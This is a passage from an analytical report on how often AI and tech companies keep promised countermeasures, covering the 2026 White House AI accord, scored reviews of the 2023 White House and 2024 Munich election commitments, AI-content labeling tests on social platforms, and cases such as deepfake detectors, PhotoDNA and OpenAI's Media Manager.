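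Still, the comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, because none of the earlier trials and all of the later ones registered in advance, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a visible benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could make some other explanations less likely. For instance, tougher comparison treatments do not account for the change, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo. But 55 trials from one funder are a small sample, and even this careful search lost some cases, because 10 of the 84 trials whose main results they looked for had never published any.

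A company testing a detector can vary the language, text length, subject and kind of editing, then announce the combination that gave the best result. A good result is much more informative if the company has to name one test in advance.

### A register of promises, starting with the 2026 accord

The same idea could work for promised countermeasures. On the day a company made a promise, the keeper of a public register would save a copy and write down the test for success. On the due date, two scorers would check whether the promise had met that test and publish their verdict with the evidence. The keeper would never delete an entry, even if the company dropped the project. Ideally, the keeper would have no stake in the companies or their reputation.

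The White House accord of 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", would make a convenient first set of entries. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest. The standards are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), and the White House announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety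 commitments*).

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published five dated commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. A register could enter them like this, with the checks and the last column added by the keeper:

| Due | Commitment by each company | What scorers could check | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
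| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Does the team exist, with named duties? | Organizational |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Is there a signed contract? | Organizational |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Is there a public document with dates? | Organizational, about technical work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Are there written standards, and does the company apply them? | Partly technical |
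| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent board members to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Did the committee meet? | Organizational |

In early December 2026, all of these cases are unfinished, so the scoring rules should be written now. Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline long before anyone learned whether its controls worked. The word "minimum" in the January commitment has no obvious meaning and needs a definition. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee never met could say that it had aimed to. The scorers should therefore record whether the meeting happened and note the soft wording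 beside the result.

The September promises should stay in the register as separate, undated entries, checked at fixed intervals. The register would also have to record that xAI signed in September but the December list has SpaceX instead. Otherwise, scorers could later disagree about which company was responsible for which promise.

The 30 entries from five commitments by six companies are not independent tests, because the companies agreed to the same terms with the same government. If the White House postponed a deadline, all six might miss it together. Adding the entries to a base rate for technical countermeasures without labeling them by type would also be a mistake. Suppose every company set up its team, hired its auditor, published its roadmap and held its board meeting on time, but none had working standards for its controls by the end of January. The register would show 24 of 30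 promises kept, or 80 percent, even though every company missed the commitment closest to a technical defense.

A public register might also lead some companies to try harder to meet dates that outsiders are watching, and others to stop giving dates or use vaguer words. The register's keeper should therefore publish the number of new promises each year and the share that nobody can score, so that readers can see if the success rate is rising while companies make fewer promises that can be checked.

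## What do complete lists of AI companies' promises show?

Researchers have scored two full lists of AI companies' public commitments, one from the White House in 2023 and one from a 2024 accord on deceptive election content. Both reviews cover every signatory, so they include promises that never became notorious. But the reviewers relied on what companies published or reported about themselves and did not test any products. Since 2025, journalists and academics have tested one promised countermeasure, the labeling of AI-made images and video, by posting such files and checking for a label.

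### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern testing, research and reporting. In the fifth, the clearest case of a promised countermeasure, the companies agreed to develop and deploy ways to "enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). They could use watermarks, provenance (a record of where a file came from), or both.

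The commitments do not define success, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. One is whether a company's rewards for reporting security flaws also cover its AI systems. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence for a yes. Press reports and leaks did not count.

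Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on 30 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. This is only moderate agreement, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the remaining scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got that point for partnering with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

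The average company scored 53.3 percent, though the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives 54 percent and the first version gave 52.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple last with 4.

Most of the 30 questions are about things other than countermeasures, and some were very easy to satisfy, so the scores don't show that promised countermeasures arrive about half the time. Every company got a point for describing what its models can do, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. Every company also got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium.

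### Why provenance scored 92 percent

For the fifth commitment, four questions cover whether a company marks AI-made audio, marks AI-made images and video, offers a tool for recognizing its own output, and works with others on a common standard. The average score was 92.2 percent, the highest for any commitment, and 14 of the 16 companies got full marks.

Half of the companies, however, made no audio or visual models. They had nothing to mark and got the points anyway, or "vacuously", as Wang and colleagues put it. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent. (The first version of the paper gives the same average but counts seven companies.) Six of these eight got full marks and Apple got none, which leaves three points out of four for Stability AI. The overall score is then

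(8 × 4 + 6 × 4 + 3 + 0) / 64 = 59/64 = 92.2 percent.

Excluding the eight companies that had nothing to mark, the rate is 27/32, or about 84 percent. If they counted as failures, it would be 27/64, or 42 percent. The rule for counting promises that do not apply can change the rate by 50 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to rely on marking needs the 84 percent figure, since it covers only the companies whose tools can make a fake picture.

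Even the 84 percent probably overstates the companies' ability to deliver something new. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which oversees a standard called Content Credentials. A file with Content Credentials carries a signed record of the camera, editing software or AI system that produced it. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organizations had begun developing the standard in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Some companies were therefore promising to continue a project they had already started. Political parties also keep promises to continue existing policies more often than promises to change them.

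### When silence counts as failure

The lowest score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company described its security practices for weights, had a program against insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Eleven companies got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three.

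The final paper gives the average as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores. Three companies scored two points each, and Amazon and Google scored one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 16.7 percent.

A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so comparing this figure with the 84 percent for provenance does not show that companies kept one promise and broke the other. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it guards its weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. The true rate could be anywhere from 17 percent, if none of the companies that stayed silent were doing what the questions asked, to 100 percent,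 if all of them were, and the public documents cannot narrow this range.

Outsiders can score provenance promises much more easily, because anyone can generate an image and inspect the file. A base rate based on public documents will tend to be too low for countermeasures that only insiders can see, and the error will be largest for the most secretive companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require evidence, such as a report after six months on what each company did and whether it changed anything because of its promise.

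### The Munich accord on elections

Technology companies presented a second set of promises at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year. The promises, set out in *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024), cover convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or mislead people about how to vote. They do not cover written text.

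The signatories committed to eight steps "through 2024". They would develop technology against deceptive content, assess their models, try to detect and respond to fakes on their platforms, share methods with each other, explain their policies to the public, consult outside experts, and support public education. The technical promises are weakly worded, with companies "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate" and "seeking to detect" deceptive content.

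*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, assessed the accord's signatories, which by then numbered 27 and included Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X. It looked at three occasions when companies could report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and accepted the companies' claims as true.

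Eighty-five percent of the companies answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other opportunities. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments. A commitment counted as addressed if the company reported something about it, so this figure is not a success rate. On detection, for example, X answered that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but it did not describe any method.

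These ratings also depended on whether companies reported. According to the Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report for that round, and the other 34.5 percent came from reports that left a commitment out. Adobe, for example, had helped found the coalition behind Content Credentials, and the Brennan Center rated its work on marking technology as "met" in the first two rounds. Adobe then did not reply to the December request and was rated "not met" on all eight commitments for that round.

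The Brennan Center's overall ratings partly correct for this by using each company's best result from the three rounds. On that basis, Google met all eight commitments, though its score is based on its own account of its work. GitHub met only one, but its owner, Microsoft, had replied on its behalf, and the Brennan Center counted only passages that mentioned GitHub by name.

Some details are more informative than the totals. Adobe had just signed a pledge to seek detection, but it told the senator that it did not yet consider detection tools accurate enough and was concentrating on provenance. TrueMedia, another signatory, announced in January 2025 that it was shutting down its deepfake detector and releasing the code, and closed a week later. The Brennan Center marked TrueMedia's last round "not applicable", which is fair because the company no longer existed, but anyone who had been relying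 on the detector had still lost it.

### Whether the labels reached viewers

A mark in a file helps a viewer only if it survives until someone uploads the file, the platform checks for it, and the platform shows a label where people will notice it. The reviews of promises mostly cover the first of these conditions. To test the other two, researchers have posted AI-made files to large platforms and counted the labels.

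The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the smallest of these tests, which used one video from OpenAI's Sora. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop*, by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), describes the most recent test, which used ten AI tools.

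| Test | Material posted | Platforms | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
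| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 images and videos, for 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Meta shows how a company can adopt a countermeasure without it protecting users much. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the maximum score for provenance as of the end of 2024. In March 2026, Meta's Instagram labeled 15 of 105 AI-made images. These results are compatible because the score covers the marks that Meta's AI tools add, not what Instagram viewers see.

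The Washington Post found labels missing both on platforms that had promised to label AI-made video and on platforms that had not. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label such video, but neither labeled the clip. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so they did not break their promise, but their viewers still got no notice that the clip was AI-made. YouTube was the only platform that disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to see the notice. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the clip, so nobody who downloaded it could use them to check its origin.

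Many of the failures in March 2026 happened because the AI companies marked their files in different ways and the platforms did not look for all of the marks, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. Meta's tool used a simple metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used two different versions of the C2PA standard. LinkedIn read the C2PA marks but not the simple field, so it recognized everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognized OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. Each platform recognized the output of two of the three companies, which explains why both scored 67 percent if the files were split about evenly.

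This kind of rate depends heavily on which tools people use. In the September test, platforms labeled all seven uploads of files made with Google's Gemini, but only one of seven made with Kling AI, although the Kling files also carried machine-readable marks. The 61 percent average may be a fair guide when people choose tools without thinking about labels, but not when they choose a tool to avoid labels.

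These tests were also easy, because Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the files unaltered, and 15 of the 17 still had detectable marks. They also collected 10,722 real posts from the same four platforms and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 percent, had a label. The people who posted them may have added some of those labels themselves, since creators added about 40 percent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok in the larger sample.

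Forty-three posts are too few for a precise rate, and the rate could be too high or too low. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. On the other hand, they could not count deepfakes that the platforms had already deleted. When they checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes in the whole hand-checked sample were gone.

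Viewers may also not see a label that is present. On Instagram, only 60 percent of the labels in the larger sample were directly visible, and the rest were in the post's description. If the same share applied to the September uploads, a viewer scrolling past would have seen a label on about half of them (0.82 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49), although 82 percent were labeled. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels informed people that content was AI-made, but also studies in which labeling some content made people more inclined to believe misleading content without a label. If that effect holds here, a system that misses two thirds of deepfakes could do some harm as well as good.

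### How long the promises took

It is hard to tell from either review whether anything was on time. The White House commitments had no due dates. By the end of 2024, the first group of companies had had about 17 months and averaged 69 percent, the second had had about 15 months and averaged 45 percent, and Apple had had about five months and averaged 13 percent. More time may have helped, especially compared with Apple, but two months can hardly explain the gap between the first two groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. A score at a single date also does not show whether a company began marking images in August 2023 or in December 2024.

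The Munich accord had an end date, but the Brennan Center did not record when each company took each step. At least one effort came too late, as LG AI Research cited an online course on AI ethics, developed with UNESCO, that would not start until 2026.

Repeated tests of the same platform give better evidence because they show that a countermeasure arrived between two dates. If "widely used" again means at least half, in this case half of the AI-made test files, Pinterest met that standard within about six months. It promised in April 2025 to label AI-made images and had labeled 55 percent of the test files by October. Instagram took much longer. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke publicly in February 2024 about the need to tell people when realistic content was AI-made, and Meta said that year that it would use Content Credentials to label images. In March 2026, according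 to IPTC, Instagram still did not appear to read them. By September it labeled 14 of 17 files, including all five made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used in March.

Instagram therefore seems to have passed the halfway mark between 25 and 31 months after Clegg's statement, although five files are too few for a firm comparison of the two tests. Meta had given no date, so it did not miss a deadline of its own. But a developer who released an image generator in early 2024, expecting Instagram to label its images, could have found six out of seven still unlabeled two years later.

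## What happened to past claims about detecting misuse and moderating content?

Many of the best-known promises about catching misuse are on neither of the complete lists. Companies and their leaders made them one at a time, in blog posts, speeches and testimony. Eight of these, from 2004 to 2024, show how the scoring rules work on very different promises. They were hand-picked and include famous failures and some cases that went better, so the share that succeeded isn't an estimate of how often such promises come true in general.

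### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft and several universities announced a contest to build detectors for deepfakes, which then mostly meant videos with one person's face swapped for another's. Facebook (2019) wrote that the goal was to produce "technology that everyone can use" to spot misleading AI-altered video. Facebook committed more than $10 million and opened the contest on schedule that December, but it set no date for the technology itself.

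During the Deepfake Detection Challenge, entrants could test their models on a public set of 4,000 clips made from staged footage of paid actors. The organizers then chose the winners using 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, half of them from the internet. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public set was right 82.56 percent of the time. On the hidden set, where guessing would have scored 50 percent, the winner was right only 65.18 percent of the time, and none of the 2,114 entrants reached 70 percent.

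The two figures belong to different models. The winner had ranked fourth on the public set, and the runner-up 37th. Some of the gap is probably luck, because entrants submitted 35,109 models and the best of so many scores on one test is likely to be a lucky one. But the internet videos were also much harder. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) gives the winner's log loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, as 0.198 on the actors' clips and 0.661 on the internet clips. This means the model typically gave the right answer a probability of e^(−0.198), or 82 percent, on the actors' clips and e^(−0.661), or 52 percent, on the internet clips.

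By another measure, the AUC, the best model still did better than guessing on internet videos, scoring 0.734. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Five years later, the best academic detector in a field test did about equally well, with an AUC of 0.737 on videos. For the test, reported in *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, nearly all about politics, and that journalists or fact-checkers had verified as fake or genuine. Detection may still have improved, since the fakes had improved too. Commercial tools did well on images but poorly on video. Several vendors advertised an accuracy above 98 percent, but four of the nine image tools scored below 65 percent.

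Accuracy can be misleading here. About 82 percent of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three commercial video tools. The cut-off of catching half of all targets has the same weakness, since a detector that flags everything would pass. A scorer should therefore also limit false alarms, for instance to 5 percent of genuine files. Assuming bell-shaped scores with the same spread for fake and genuine files, the AUC gives a rough idea of how many fakes each detector would catch within that limit:

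| Detector and material | AUC | Estimated share of fakes caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best contest entry, internet videos, 2020 | 0.734 | 22% |
| Best academic detector, political videos, 2025 | 0.737 | 23% |
| Best commercial detector, political videos, 2025 | 0.780 | 29% |
| GPT-5, a general-purpose model, political videos, 2025 | 0.853 | 44% |
| Best commercial detector, political images, 2025 | 0.962 | 80% |

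On these estimates, image detection passes the test, but video detection fails it even when no one tries to evade the detector. The estimates for the political videos are especially rough because only about 32 of those videos were genuine. The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on the use. A rate of 5% might be tolerable for a journalist checking one suspicious clip. But Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one in a million uploaded videos may be a deepfake, so at that rate a platform scanning a million uploads would raise about 50,000 false alarms to find one fake.

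Newer generators make fakes harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video models. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an older collection of fakes. Human viewers recognized only 52.6 percent of the fakes. But all nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so their scores are mainly evidence that detectors go out of date. They do not show how well a vendor could do by training on recent fakes.

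Some failures also come from poor setup. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retuned a simple open method and raised its accuracy on real deepfakes from 2024 by 18 points, to 81 percent, one point below the best commercial tool. Contests have improved as well. In the contest described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organizers released the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. When they ran the top entries on a private set, the rankings hardly changed. Entrants therefore probably had not tuned their models to the public test, but a stable ranking is little evidence of how the models would do on next year's fakes.

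Other kinds of machine-learning defense have a similar record when independent researchers re-test them. Athalye and colleagues (2018) at least partly defeated 7 of 9 published defenses, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 of 13, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 of 12.

### A text classifier that lasted 170 days

OpenAI released a free tool on 31 January 2023 that judged from the text alone whether AI had written it. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI warned that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible, but argued that good classifiers could still help. In OpenAI's tests, the tool caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones.

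Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, OpenAI's tool would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so three quarters of the flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of technical failure, but it chose when to do so, since it had published the poor figures on the first day. The case also shows why a record needs an end date for each stage, because the classifier was still available after three months but gone after six.

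### Matching known abuse images, on servers and on phones

Hash matching, the most successful of the eight countermeasures, has the narrow job of finding copies of known child abuse images. It turns an image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of the known images. The kind of hash used stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed one such system, PhotoDNA, in 2009, and Microsoft donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material. Facebook adopted it in 2011, and many other large platforms later used it or something similar. In 2023 NCMEC received more than 36 million reports, most of them from online platforms.

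Hash matching is widely used. It works against people who share copies of known images, but heavy editing can defeat it, and it can't recognize new images, including AI-generated ones. Farid and Microsoft could deliver it because the program only has to recognize copies, not judge what a picture shows.

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would bring hash matching to iPhones in the United States by the end of the year. The phone would compute the fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple's staff could review matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at one in a trillion per year.

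Privacy advocates objected that the phone would search its owner's files, and that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as protest images. Within about two weeks, researchers had extracted the matching program from existing iPhone software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version and that its servers would run a second check. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and canceled it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning privately stored photos could create new openings for attackers and lead to wider surveillance.

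Apple had a working system but decided not to deploy it, mainly because of the privacy objection. The plan was so controversial because the search would run on the customer's own phone. The matching pictures may have contributed to the decision, but the general technique had by then worked on other companies' servers for over a decade, so someone predicting the outcome from the technology alone would have expected success.

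On the same day, Apple had announced another child-safety feature that warns children about nude images in its Messages app, and it released that feature in December 2021. A scorer should enter the two features separately.

### Zuckerberg's estimate for hate speech

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the US Senate on 10 April 2018. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he was optimistic that "over a five to 10 year period" Facebook would have AI tools that could understand some of the nuances of hate speech and flag it more accurately. He said the technology was not ready. Quartz reported that Facebook still relied on users to flag such posts, which came in many languages.

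This forecast gave a range of dates, April 2023 to April 2028, but no measure of success. As of December 2026, the case is still unfinished. On a generous reading, the forecast has already come true, since current language models can explain slang and irony in many languages. A stricter reading, closer to what worried the senators, would require AI to find most of the hate speech on Facebook.

Facebook's published figures do not settle this. Zuckerberg told the same hearing that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. NDTV reported that critics, including the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, thought Facebook was exaggerating. By 2021, Facebook claimed a similar figure for hate speech, about 97 percent.

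Both percentages leave out whatever Facebook failed to remove. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 500, including 485 that AI found first. Facebook can truthfully report that AI found 97 percent of the messages Facebook removed, although 95 percent of all the hateful messages are still up. The real gap may have been about that large, since the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 on an internal estimate that Facebook was removing posts responsible for only 3 to 5 percent of the views of hate speech.

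In January 2025 Meta (formerly Facebook) narrowed its rules on hateful content. It also stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations, and would act on those only when a user reported them. Meta said the systems had been making too many mistakes and removing too much legitimate speech. It kept the automated search for terrorism, child exploitation, fraud and other serious violations. Even if Meta's tools become much better by April 2028, the company may not use them for everything Zuckerberg discussed in 2018.

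### Media Manager

OpenAI made a more definite promise in May 2024. Writers, photographers and other creators were objecting that AI companies trained models on their work without permission. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them. The company wrote, "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025".

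In June OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that it planned a worldwide launch in "early 2025", slightly later than it had said before, according to OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024). The tool would recognize a work by how it looked or sounded anywhere on the internet, so owners would not have to attach a label that someone else could remove.

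OpenAI missed both dates. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported in January that the company had last mentioned the tool the previous August, when a spokesperson called it "still in development". A former employee had told TechCrunch that they did not remember anyone working on it. This suggests OpenAI lost interest, though the evidence is one anonymous person's memory. The task was also hard, and a lawyer quoted in the same article pointed out that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever had a working version.

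On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made a similar-sounding promise in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. It agreed to honor a shared signal that website owners can put in robots.txt, a file with instructions for programs that collect web pages. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also announced their support (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The signal will save website owners from writing a separate rule for each company.

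The new signal does much less than Media Manager would have done. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site doesn't control that site's robots.txt file. OpenAI made this point in 2024, when it called such controls "incomplete solutions" and offered Media Manager as the answer. The new signal is therefore a separate promise, due at the end of April 2027 if "in the coming months" means six months.

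### A likeness detector that shipped

In September 2024 YouTube said it was developing a tool to help people find AI-made videos that show their faces. It gave no launch date. It started a pilot with a talent agency that December, and in October 2025 began offering the tool to creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with them. To use it, creators prove their identity and record a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for that face in other people's uploads, and creators can ask YouTube to remove videos it finds.

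The tool took 13 months to reach ordinary creators. YouTube had an advantage over OpenAI because it had run a system for finding copies of copyrighted music and video since 2007 and controls the site it searches. Looking for one known face is also easier than deciding whether any video on the internet is fake.

This counts as a success at the "available" stage, at least for those creators. It is unclear whether the tool is widely used or effective, because YouTube has not published the share of fakes the tool finds. YouTube also warned early users that their matches could include genuine clips of themselves.

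### Did anyone solve spam?

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted at the World Economic Forum in January 2004 that spam would be "solved" within two years. He expected that senders would have to prove they were human, make their computers solve a small puzzle for each message, or risk having to pay if the recipient did not want the message. Each requirement would barely burden an ordinary person but would be prohibitive for someone sending millions of messages.

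None of these became a normal part of email. The industry mostly turned to better filters and to technical checks on where a message really came from. Whether Gates was right depends on what "solved" means:

| Meaning of "solved" | By January 2006 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People stop sending spam | No | No. Kaspersky, a security company, classed 47 percent of email as spam in 2024 |
| People rarely see spam | Not in general | Yes, for many users. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the average Gmail inbox |
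| Fraud by email stops | No | No |

On the second meaning, Gates was right about the result but wrong about the method, and his date was off by up to nine years. The 0.1 percent figure is Google's claim about its own product, but few people who remember email in 2004 would doubt that filters have improved.

The right definition for a release decision depends on the harm. A developer worried about junk advertising could count spam filters as a success. For a developer worried about a model that writes convincing fraudulent messages, the third row matters more, because a thief can profit from a single message that gets through.

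### The eight cases side by side

The next table uses the same four stages as before and the 5 percent limit on false alarms for detectors. For tools that only the company would run, "available" means the company has put them into service.

| Promise | Due | Built | Available | Widely used | Effective against evasion | Status in December 2026 | Main reason for any shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
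| Gates: spam "solved" (2004) | January 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Filters work well, but spam and fraud continue | Technical, and a vague goal |
| Microsoft: PhotoDNA (2009) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, for known images only | In routine use | Technical limit |
| Zuckerberg: AI for hate speech (2018) | April 2023 to April 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until Meta cut back in 2025 | No, on a 2021 estimate | Unfinished | Technical, then a changed goal |
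| Facebook and partners: deepfake detection for everyone (2019) | None | Yes | Yes, as free code | Not known | No | Video detection remains unreliable | Technical |
| Apple: image matching on phones (2021) | End of 2021 | Yes | No | No | Not tested in use | Canceled in 2022 | Privacy objection, so Apple did not deploy it |
| OpenAI: text classifier (2023) | At launch | Yes | For 170 days | Not known | No | Withdrawn in 2023 | Technical |
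| OpenAI: Media Manager (2024) | "By 2025" | No evidence | No | No | No | No launch; a narrower signal promised | Probably loss of interest |
| YouTube: likeness detection (2024) | None | Yes | Yes, for eligible creators | Not known | Not known | In service | None known at the first two stages |

Seven of the eight had a working version, so the success rate would be very high if we counted prototypes, but very low if we counted only tools that clearly hold up against evasion. Neither figure is a base rate. PhotoDNA and the text classifier also weren't promises in the usual sense, because their makers announced them when they were ready.

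### Why the cause matters for the next prediction

Countermeasures that fail to arrive can offer different lessons about later ones. OpenAI withdrew its classifier because it did not work well enough, so a rival planning to judge text in the same way should expect similar trouble. Apple's cancellation is a serious warning for anyone who plans to search files on people's own devices, but it is little evidence against image matching itself.

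Suppose that companies promised ten detectors, in an invented example. Four worked, three reached users but failed, and the companies built the other three but never released them. The overall success rate is 40 percent. Now a company promises an eleventh detector, and a new law compels it to release what it builds. The three unreleased detectors are no longer a good guide, and of the seven that reached users, four worked. The estimate for the new detector is therefore

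4/7 = 57 percent.

Counting the three unreleased detectors as successes would raise the success rate to 70 percent, which is too optimistic because nobody knows whether they would have worked. Even the 57 percent figure assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. If the companies withheld them because they privately doubted the detectors' quality, the true rate is lower.

The cause also affects how quickly a countermeasure could still arrive. A company that is withholding a working tool can change its mind within months, as OpenAI did with its text watermark once European law required marking. A technical failure usually takes longer to fix, and a legal deadline can't guarantee a solution. When a company has lost interest, it helps to know whether anyone is still working on the tool, but that is hard to learn from outside.

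The cause of failure also determines whether it helps to have several companies promising the same thing. Suppose three companies each have a 50 percent chance of failing to deliver a detector. If the risk is that each loses interest independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If they all depend on the same unsolved technical problem, they may well fail together, and the chance stays close to 50 percent. Video detectors trained on the same old fakes are closer to the second situation.

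Changed goals are a different kind of risk, because a company can then remove a countermeasure that has already arrived. Meta cut back its automated searches nearly seven years after Zuckerberg's testimony. A developer who counted on those searches when releasing a model in 2024 would have been relying on a policy that Meta could change at any time.

The causes are harder to score than the stages because companies have reasons to choose a flattering explanation, such as user feedback rather than technical failure. A record should therefore give the company's stated reason and any outside evidence separately, and allow for more than one cause. For Media Manager, OpenAI does not appear to have given a reason, and the outside evidence is mostly one former employee's account, so "loss of interest" should stay marked as probable until someone who worked on the project explains what happened.

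## How much repair did defenders complete with early access to Claude Mythos?

Most of the promises described so far left little data. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos models, is better documented because Anthropic publishes running counts of the software flaws its models find and the patches that follow. Glasswing is one of the few defender-first windows with measured results, although the same counts give repair rates anywhere from 0.6 to 12.4 percent.

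### What Anthropic announced in April

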